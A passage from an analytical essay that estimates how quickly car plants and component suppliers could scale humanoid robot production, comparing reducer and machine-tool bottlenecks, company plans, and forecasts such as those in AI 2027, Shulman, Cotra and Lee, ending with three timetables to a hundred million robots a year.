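| Demand shock, tenfold in three years | 2.2-fold | 7 |
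| Demand shock, 30-fold in three years | 3.1-fold | 5 |

Todd says many large companies have sustained growth of about 30% a year and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, suppliers would need 20 years, as the commenter estimated. The two demand-shock rates are close to the 2.8-fold yearly growth in American fighter production during the war. At those rates, suppliers would be making the parts for 100 million humanoids within five to seven years, if growth continued that long.

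New machines alone seem unlikely to deliver a 30-fold increase. If machines last ten years, toolmakers normally replace a tenth of the world's stock each year. If they raised output sixfold at once, about what American toolmakers achieved over the whole war, the stock would grow to only 2.5 times its original size in three years, after allowing for worn-out machines. Robot suppliers could grow faster than that only by taking machines from other uses.

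The car industry's gear shops are the obvious source of more planetary reducers. If the earlier guess of 450 million gear sets a year is about right, switching a tenth of that capacity would give 45 million, or 15 times today's output of planetary reducers. That is enough for 7.5 million humanoids, which is within Denain and Rivière's range. Parts makers may therefore have to convert as well, and converting them would be more useful than converting the assembly halls. Their machines would still need new tooling and, in many cases, better precision.

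Evidence from 2025 doesn't yet show growth on this scale. According to MarketPublishers, suppliers made about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids that year and had capacity for about 19,000. If each humanoid used ten, that capacity would be enough for 1,900 robots. Supplying a million would mean expanding it more than 500-fold or adapting screw lines that now serve other customers. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 1.5 million robots is based on roller screws of every kind, most of which go to other industries.

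### Car-parts firms that have moved into robots

In Gasgoo's *Foreign Tier 1 Suppliers Begin "Selling Scenarios" to Robotics Companies* (2026), Wang Xianbin of the Gasgoo Research Institute, which follows the car industry, estimates that the supply chains for cars and robots overlap by 60% to 70%. The article gives no method for this estimate. McKinsey finds the overlap in motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings, but very little in force sensors. The remaining 30% to 40% could therefore include the parts that are hardest to get.

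One response to the shortage of machine tools is to press gears into shape instead of cutting them. Schaeffler does this with strain wave gears because it says cutting them with precision machines could become a major bottleneck. The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026) reports that pressing takes seconds where machining takes minutes, cuts manufacturing costs by more than 25%, and uses over 75% less material. A toolmaker still has to grind the dies, but one set of dies can shape many gears.

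These are the company's own claims, including that its pressed gears match machined ones in torque and efficiency. But it has long experience with the process and has supplied more than 2 million pressed strain wave gearboxes over the past ten years, drawing on its work for carmakers. That is about 200,000 a year, enough for 17,000 humanoids with twelve gearboxes each. To supply a million humanoids a year, it would have to make 60 times as many.

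In October 2026 Schaeffler also opened a factory for robot joints in Taicang, near Shanghai. Monika (2026), in *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training*, reports that it covers about 7,500 square metres and has six humanoids working on the joint line. The site is only slightly larger than Agility's RoboFab. Schaeffler set up the company that runs the factory early in the year, so the project took less than ten months.

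The table lists what Schaeffler and other large firms have said they will make for humanoids. The Korean entries come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Actuators become new battleground in humanoid robot race* (2026), Bosch's from dpa-AFX's *Bosch startet 2027 Produktion von Robotern im Schwarzwald* (2026), and the Chinese ones from The Body Problem.

| Company | Product | Stated start or size |
|---|---|---|
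| Schaeffler, Germany | Joint modules and pressed strain wave gears | €400 million of orders; gears from 2027 |
| Bosch, Germany | Whole robots, for the British start-up Humanoid | 2027, no number given |
| Hyundai Mobis, South Korea | Actuators for Atlas | 30,000 units in 2028 |
| LG Electronics, South Korea | Actuators, for its own robot and other makers | 2027 |
| Sanhua, China | Linear actuators for Tesla | $685 million order, unconfirmed |
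| Tuopu, China | Rotary joint modules for Tesla | No figure |

Most of these dates are one or two years after the companies entered the business. McKinsey describes an unnamed car and industrial supplier, probably Schaeffler, that went from no humanoid business to being a key actuator supplier in under two years. This is encouraging for the conversion argument because it happened without a demand shock. But it only shows how fast a firm can enter the business, and the quantities are still small.

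If actuators make up half of a $30,000 parts bill, Schaeffler's total orders would be enough for roughly 30,000 robots. On the same assumption, Sanhua's reported order would supply all the actuators for about 46,000 robots, or perhaps twice as many robots if it covers only linear actuators. Tesla plans to build a million robots a year in Fremont. The Hyundai Mobis figure matches Hyundai's plan for 30,000 Atlas robots, so "units" probably means sets of actuators. If it means single actuators, the total would be enough for only about a thousand robots.

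Some parts suppliers are also becoming robot customers. Gasgoo reports that Aptiv, which makes car electronics and connectors, plans to bring in hundreds of humanoids from the Chinese company Tars and a partner, while selling those companies computing and power-management parts. The robots learn to pick up and insert parts on Aptiv's lines. This could eventually let parts makers expand without hiring as many people, although the robots can't yet replace machine tools or the engineers who run them.

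### Where the suppliers are

No country makes every part of a good robot joint in large numbers. The Japanese Harmonic Drive group has about 85% of the world market for strain wave gears, according to The Body Problem, and also has plants in Massachusetts and Germany. One of its Japanese plants can make 220,000 gears a month, or 2.6 million a year. At about 12 gears per robot, that is enough for 220,000 humanoids a year if other customers bought none.

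China ships most of the world's humanoids but still buys many of its best parts abroad. Cheung testified to a US congressional commission that China relied on foreign torque sensors and strain wave gears, though it was quickly building up its own production (*Made in China 2025*, 2025). In November 2025 the commission estimated that China imported about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, mostly from Japan and Europe. Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens held 69% of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools. If China's gear makers rushed to expand, they might therefore have to wait for Japanese and German equipment.

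Chinese parts makers are catching up. Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's strain wave market since 2018 and may have overtaken Harmonic Drive there, but this took several years in a market that was growing without any shock. Unitree's plan to raise its capacity to 75,000 humanoids a year should give Chinese parts makers another reason to expand, according to the market researcher TrendForce in I-Connect007.

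According to The Body Problem, Sanhua and Tuopu assemble Tesla's joint modules in China, using some parts that still come from Japan and Europe. In February 2026 the two companies and three other Chinese suppliers got approval to build robot-parts factories in Thailand. The essay argues that Tesla chose these suppliers because they were cheaper, faster and already producing at scale. American and allied suppliers could make many of the parts, but had too few orders to justify comparable factories.

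A country with car plants but few suppliers of robot joints could convert its assembly lines quickly and still have to import the joints. South Korea has one of the world's largest carmakers, yet its companies make only about 40% of their robot materials and components at home, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Even the Atlas prototype that Hyundai showed in January 2026 used foreign actuators.

If a country converted plants that make ten million cars a year and built one robot in place of each car, it would need about 20 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now, the same number that Tesla's planned line in Texas would need. In a demand shock, other robot makers would want the same parts, and the countries that make them would probably supply their own factories first.

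The United States would need machine tools to equip its own gear plants. It is the world's fourth-largest maker of them, but it ranks 25th out of 29 countries relative to the size of its economy, according to The Body Problem. It imports grinding machines mainly from Germany, Taiwan and Japan, so the tariffs on machinery that the US government has been considering would make it more expensive to build the suppliers it lacks.

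In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026). That would encourage companies to assemble robots in America, where converted car plants could be useful. If the US government also restricted Chinese components, which it was considering in February, those plants would need new joint suppliers before reaching full output.

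## From converted plants to a lag in years

If reducer makers grew as fast as American fighter production did during World War II, they would need about five years to supply a hundred million humanoids a year. Some forecasters expect a lag of only a year or two, while others expect decades. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about how fast factories can change, and partly because they measure the lag over different periods.

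### What each forecast measures

Shulman gave Patel one of the shortest estimates. He thought the existing robot industry, converted car plants and AI-directed workers could build enough robots in less than a year to outproduce human arms and feet. Robots could do that and still be unable to do some factory jobs, because the comparison covers only total output. If three billion people do physical work and a robot running day and night replaces four of them, the world would need 750 million robots. At Shulman's billion a year, the plants would need nine months at full output, which leaves three months to convert them. The estimate makes more sense if each robot does the work of ten people, or if the year starts once the plants are running.

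Kokotajlo was about as optimistic in January 2025. Replying to Todd, he guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, and that most of them would be much more sophisticated than today's. He found it easier to imagine this going faster than slower, but said he might be biased. *AI 2027*, published three months later, gives a rate about an eightieth as high at roughly the same point.

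In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. By late 2029, people realize that they are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy, so the lag is about two years. According to Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, Kokotajlo later described the robot economy as arriving "in months".

When Kokotajlo and a co-author discussed the scenario with Patel in April 2025, Patel guessed a much longer lag. Kokotajlo asked him to suppose that an army of superintelligences existed in early 2028 and that the US president was eager to use them, and asked when there would be enough automated factories to carry on if every human died. Patel said perhaps 2040. Kokotajlo summed up the difference as ten years for Patel and one year for himself.

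In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a similar end point. Cotra works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain its machines and keep growing without any human help, including in mines and chip factories. She thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years from today, including the time needed to develop the AI. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

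Lee also gives a figure that is closer to the lag. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots in use. His estimate starts from a finished robot body, whereas Shulman's starts from AI that may still have to design one.

Todd, like Denain and Rivière, estimates production rates but does not date the end of human factory work. For the end of 2030, three years after their assumed demand shock, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, so they count only about two years of full-speed production. Passing 15 million a year would take unusual luck with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands. They leave out the effect of robots helping to build more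 robots, which they expect to speed up production after the first few waves.

The lag depends on the production rate and on how many robots manufacturing needs, which has to be guessed. If factories worldwide have 300 million manual workers and each robot replaces three, allowing for charging and repairs, manufacturing needs 100 million robots. Both assumptions are rough guesses. Building that many would take 13 years at a constant 7.5 million a year, the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, or five or six weeks at Todd's billion a year.

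| Forecast | What it measures | Who manages | Main limits considered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, to Patel | Robots outproduce human arms and feet | Superhuman AI, with people as hands | Cost of building factories quickly | Under a year |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 | A billion robots a year | Superintelligence, with government help | Wartime growth, sped up | About a year after superintelligence |
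| *AI 2027* | A million robots a month | Superintelligence in special zones | Time to convert factories | About a year after superintelligence |
| Patel, 2025 | Robot economy that could survive without people | Superintelligence | Learning by trial and error across the economy | 10 to 12 years |
| Todd | A billion robots a year | Ordinary managers | Car industry's tonnage, robot cost | Perhaps under 5 years, or 17 without car plants |
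| Denain and Rivière | Output three years after a shock | Ordinary managers | Factory construction, reducers | 5 to 10 million a year is plausible |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 100 million to a billion durable robots in use | Not stated | Cost, repairs, rules | 10 to 20 years from a prototype |

Todd guesses that superintelligence could make a scale-up two to ten times faster. That would cut his 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5 years, and his five years for converted plants to between six months and two and a half years. The six-month figure can't be right, since Tesla took nearly that long just to get from its last car at Fremont to its first robot.

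### The one-year conversion in *AI 2027*

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the scenario, explained to Patel how the team had estimated a million robots a month. OpenAI was then worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined, so an AI company could buy their factories. The fastest conversion the team had found was the wartime switch to bombers, which took about three years from the decision to the production of a bomber an hour. Alexander called that effort a comedy of errors. He and his co-authors assumed that a superintelligence could avoid the errors and finish in a third of the time, about a year.

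*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Willow Run as the precedent. Willow Run was a new plant, so it is weak evidence about converting an old one. It reached peak output about 40 months after construction began, and a third of that is 13 months, which is close enough to the scenario's one year.

The scale is harder to accept. A million robots a month, at 80 kg each, would weigh 80,000 tonnes. In its best month, Willow Run made 428 bombers, which weighed a little under 7,000 tonnes in total at about 16 tonnes each. The scenario therefore needs about a dozen Willow Runs, all finished in a third of the time. The target is also seven or eight times Tesla's 2025 sales of its two main models, which were about 130,000 a month. It would be only four times Tesla's output if Tesla made about a quarter of a million cars a month, as Alexander thought.

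If converted plants made one robot for each car they used to make, producing 12 million robots a year would take every car plant in the United States, including Tesla's, and a few more abroad. The robots would also need 24 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible in three years, but the timeline in *AI 2027* allows about one year. Superintelligent designers might find a way around the need for reducers, but the scenario doesn't describe how.

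In its notes, *AI 2027* gives a different speed-up, about five times the wartime pace with a million superintelligences in charge. Whether three or five is possible depends on how much of a conversion is thinking and how much is physical work. If AI made all the planning, design and management instantaneous and left the physical work unchanged, then

speed-up = total time ÷ time spent on physical work that nothing else can overlap

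Unless that physical work can be shortened, a threefold speed-up is possible only if it took up no more than a third of the original project, and a fivefold one only if it took up no more than a fifth. A fifth of Willow Run's 40 months is eight months, in which Ford would have had to put up the building, install the machines and reach a rate of one bomber an hour. More money and crews could shorten the physical work, so a threefold speed-up doesn't seem absurd, but a fivefold one looks too high for a first conversion.

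The notes also estimate how fast a robot economy could copy itself. They put the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant at well under a million tons, based on a comparison with the 365,000-ton Empire State Building, and its output at about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A factory that makes more than its own weight in a year suggests a doubling time of less than a year.

The result is very different for humanoid robots. Car plants make about 150 kg of cars per square foot a year, but a robot plant with Denain and Rivière's output per square foot would make only 7 kg of humanoids. If the plant weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, about 130 kg, it would need about 18 years to produce its own weight. With the output per square foot Tesla plans for Fremont, it would need about 20 months. A factory shed is much lighter than a skyscraper, which would shorten these times, but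 a car plant also assembles parts made in other factories, and the comparison leaves those factories out.

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he is skeptical of the one-year conversion, but that his objections are vague and his co-authors have researched the question. He told Patel there was only about a 20% chance of things moving as fast as they do in the scenario as a whole, an estimate he attributed to Kokotajlo.

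### What AI direction adds to a conversion

AI-directed labour would matter most at the start, when there are few robots. Shulman suggested to Patel that physical movement might be about 10% of the work people now do, so moving office workers into manual jobs could increase the manual workforce about tenfold. AI coaching might also bring workers in poor countries close to the output of the best-paid workers in rich ones. But his simplified case ignores the time needed to build tools for all these people.

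That matters a lot for robot joints, because a grinding machine takes five minutes per gear no matter who loads it. More workers help in final assembly, where people do most of the work. At the staffing ratios discussed earlier, a hundred million robots a year would need between 400,000 and 5 million workers, and the car industry alone could supply many of them. Experienced people are much scarcer, because very few crews have fitted out a humanoid line. AI coaching would let a hundred plants convert at once, each with a crew that worked as if it had done the job before.

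Workers would also have to accept the job. Forethought expects human adaptability and regulation to determine how fast AI-directed labour spreads. In *AI 2027* displaced workers take the jobs for very high salaries and shares in the companies. Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand people could plausibly be enough to help millions of robots near the end of the transition. Lee thinks many more would be needed, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces all over the world.

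Running plants day and night is a simpler way to raise output. A plant with two eight-hour shifts five days a week runs for 80 of the week's 168 hours. If it operated all week except for a tenth of the time lost to maintenance, it would run for 151 hours and make almost twice as much with the same machines. AI could supervise the night shifts, which companies find hard to staff with experienced engineers. The gain is smaller for gear makers that already run their most expensive machines around the clock.

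AI could also redesign the robot to use fewer scarce parts. The reference humanoid has 22 reducers. A version with wheels and simple grippers might need ten, mostly in the arms. Making a hundred million of those a year would take a billion reducers, 59 times the 17 million of all types that the world makes now, assuming makers can switch between types. The standard design would need 200 times today's output of planetary reducers. If reducer output grew 3.1-fold a year, the fastest growth that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, the simpler robot would reach a hundred million a year only about a year sooner, because output would be tripling every year anyway.

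Alexander's best argument for a bigger gain is that AI could give each part more attention than a human manager can. He told Patel that SpaceX moved faster than NASA partly because Musk pressed his staff about individual parts, but that Musk's working hours limited how many he could cover. A company with enough AI could assign a full-time AI copy to each of the about 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain, or to each of the 10,000 unique items in Optimus.

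Patel replied that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence would learn more from each failure than the best human engineers do. Both may be right. A factory that makes thousands of robots a week produces failures to learn from much faster than a rocket program does, and Figure's 24-fold gain in under four months shows how quickly a new line can improve. But faults that appear only after months of use would still take months to find.

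### Delays that AI cannot plan away

Machine delivery is the most important of these. An AI could order machines on the first day, find idle ones in other industries and catch mistakes in the drawings before anyone cuts metal, but toolmakers would still have to build the new ones. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argued that tooling and supply chains, not design, have always held factories back.

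Curing causes smaller delays in many places. Motor makers fix windings with resin and magnets with glue, and both take hours to harden. The concrete under a heavy press or grinder usually takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. Builders can use faster mixes, and chemists, human or AI, may find better resins. A good schedule can also keep other crews busy while materials cure.

AI could choose the most informative durability tests, but it can't make a joint wear faster in normal use. This matters for the lag because the first big waves of robots would all have the same joints. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week, which would make it uneconomic whatever it cost to build. A firm in a hurry might accept robots that last six months, but it would then need six times as many robots and joints as if they lasted three years.

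Shipping adds less time. Heavy machines from Japan or Germany spend weeks at sea on the way to an American plant. A buyer with enough money could fly some of them in, and Chinese plants would often have a supplier nearby.

The delay from tacit knowledge is harder to estimate. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, it might take decades to get the chip factories running again. Cotra answers that AI companies would already have trained systems on such work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Cotra's answer seems stronger for robot joints, since gear grinding is much simpler than chipmaking and the experienced workers would still be there to teach the AI.

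### Who would decide to convert

A carmaker's owners would convert its plants if robots were more profitable than cars, as they probably would be at first. Suppose a line makes 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each, or $200 million. If the same line made 100,000 robots that cost $40,000 each and sold for $60,000, it would earn $2 billion. Buyers would have good reason to pay that much. Forethought estimates that a robot could do $240,000 worth of manual work a year. This starts with an American worker's $40,000, triples it because the robot could run day and night, and doubles the result because it could match the best workers. Even if the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

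Forethought estimates that robots could double in number in about a year or less, rather than in five months, after allowing for factory costs and savings from AI. Today's robot price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over many years. Shulman explained to Patel that a firm that wants to double all its equipment in one year has to recover the cost of a new factory in that year instead of over ten. If the factory costs $1 billion and makes 100,000 robots a year, its share of each robot's cost rises from $1,000 to $10,000. Building the factory unusually fast adds to the cost. Shulman expected the savings from AI to be large enough to bring the doubling time well under a year.

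Conversion has a cost advantage that the forecasters don't spell out. A car plant already has its building, power supply and staff, so the owner has to recover only the cost of the new line and the lost car profits, which makes it cheaper to convert quickly. The advantage would disappear once the suitable plants had been converted, and Todd expects growth to slow at that point because new factories take longer.

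If the owners hesitated, somebody could buy them out. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI, at its 2025 value, could have bought Ford "tomorrow". A company can pay with its own shares instead of cash, and he expects investors to back a superintelligence readily. The purchase would cover the assembly plants and whatever engines and gearboxes the carmaker builds itself, but not the reducers, magnets and screws, which come mostly from independent firms in China, Japan and Germany. An AI company would therefore get more robots per dollar by buying gear makers first.

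Governments could also place orders for the robots. Alexander told Patel that without an arms race, the AIs might stay in their data centers until somebody gave them permission to act. In an arms race, he expects both Washington and Beijing to push them into the economy, because each would fear falling behind. If one country grew 50% a year and its rival 25%, he says, a delay of more than a year or two would be ruinous. Government orders would also remove an obstacle that mattered in 1940, when no carmaker would stop making cars while its competitors kept selling them.

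The country that moved first might not have the best AI. In Forethought's podcast, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in a fast industrial build-up, and whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one. China already ships nearly all the world's humanoids and can build new plants almost as fast as it can convert old ones, so it would depend less on persuading carmakers.

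Safety and labour rules would also affect the speed. In the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, governments waive most regulations. Alexander concedes that the zones wouldn't help much at first, because the existing car plants are in ordinary cities and employ ordinary workers. He suggests small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. Even there, unions would have a say in whether thousands of workers followed instructions from a headset, and an 80 kg robot that falls over can injure the person next to it.

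The rules on using robots may matter more than the rules on building them. Todd expects society to demand that robots be safer than people in some fields, as it does with self-driving cars, and thinks a backlash could keep robots out of many jobs. Factories are among the easier places to get permission to use robots, because the owner controls who goes in. A country could therefore automate its factories while banning robots from hospitals and streets, though the smaller market would give suppliers less reason to expand.

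Lee doubts that demand would be so large. He argues that for most tasks, a company can already buy a simpler machine that does 90% of the job more cheaply, and pay a person to put the box of parts next to it. As an example, he cites Starship's delivery robots, which he saw working well at a university six years earlier. The company has grown since, but its robots aren't everywhere, perhaps because they need people to maintain them and the margins are low. If the same happened with humanoids, carmakers would have no reason to give up their lines. The conversion argument assumes AI good enough to run the robots, which removes much of this objection, but repairs and wear could still keep early robots from earning back their cost.

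### Three timetables to a hundred million robots a year

The timetables below start when a maker freezes the design of a robot that can do most factory jobs. The AI to control it is assumed to exist already. They end when the world builds a hundred million humanoids, or wheeled equivalents, a year, which is the low end of the output claimed in the conversion argument. The figures are estimates based on evidence about retooling, wartime production and parts supply.

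| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Superhuman AI, with state orders | Ordinary managers with good AI tools | Ordinary managers, cautious buyers |
| Robot | Wheels and grippers, ten reducers | Humanoid with 22 reducers | Humanoid, redesigned after early failures |
| First converted lines start | 6 months | 9 to 12 months | 2 years |
| Output after three years | About 50 million a year | About 7 million a year | About 100,000 a year |
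| 100 million a year | About 3.5 years | About 6 years | About 13 years |
| 100 million robots at work | Just under 4 years | About 6 years | About 13 years |
| Step that sets the pace | Getting machines to gear makers | Expansion of joint suppliers | Proof that robots last, and owners' willingness to convert |

In the fast case, makers order tools before the design is final and convert many plants at once. The first lines start after about six months, as at Fremont. Car-parts firms begin converting their gear shops at the same time. A similar conversion took wartime engine plants about 23 months. Better management might cut that to 18, so parts from these shops would arrive in large numbers only in the second year. From then on, output depends on how fast gear makers can get grinding machines and presses. If reducer output grows 3.1-fold a year, it reaches a billion after a little over three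 and a half years.

Assembly plants would probably keep up. Half the world's car capacity would make about 40 million robots a year at one robot per car, so each line would have to become two and a half times as productive. Wartime aircraft plants became nearly four times as productive in about four years. The fast case still makes the favourable assumptions that other industries give up their reducers, that makers switch freely between gear types, and that nobody discovers a serious fault in the joints after the first ten million robots.

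Production could grow faster if AI found a good joint that needs no ground gears. Assembly would then limit the speed, and a first wave of converted plants might reach tens of millions of robots a year within about two years. That is still slower than in *AI 2027*, where production reaches a million a month in about one year.

In the middle case the makers keep the standard humanoid, and the 200-fold rise in planetary reducers takes six years, a pace halfway between the two demand-shock growth rates discussed earlier. Output after three years falls inside Denain and Rivière's plausible range of 5 to 10 million. Converted car plants are ready long before the parts, so converting more plants or converting them faster would hardly change the date. Robots that help run the parts factories might shorten the last two or three years.

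The slow case starts with two years of field trials, because buyers want proof that the joints last and regulators want proof that the robots are safe around people. Output stays near 50,000 a year during the trials, then doubles every year. Reaching a hundred million a year takes 11 doublings, or 13 years in all, which is within Lee's range of 10 to 20. Reducer makers would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year, slightly more than Denain and Rivière's minimum, so parts would rarely delay production. Ordinary caution is enough to cause a lag this long, even without great difficulty in manufacturing.

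The stock of robots catches up with the production rate fairly quickly in all three cases, because most of the robots ever built are recent. This depends on the guess that a robot replaces three workers. If it replaced only one, manufacturing would need 300 million robots. With production steady at 100 million a year and robots lasting three years, the stock would take about three years to reach 300 million after production reached that rate, and the lag in the fast case would grow to about six and a half years. More durable joints would therefore shorten the lag even if they made each robot slower to build.
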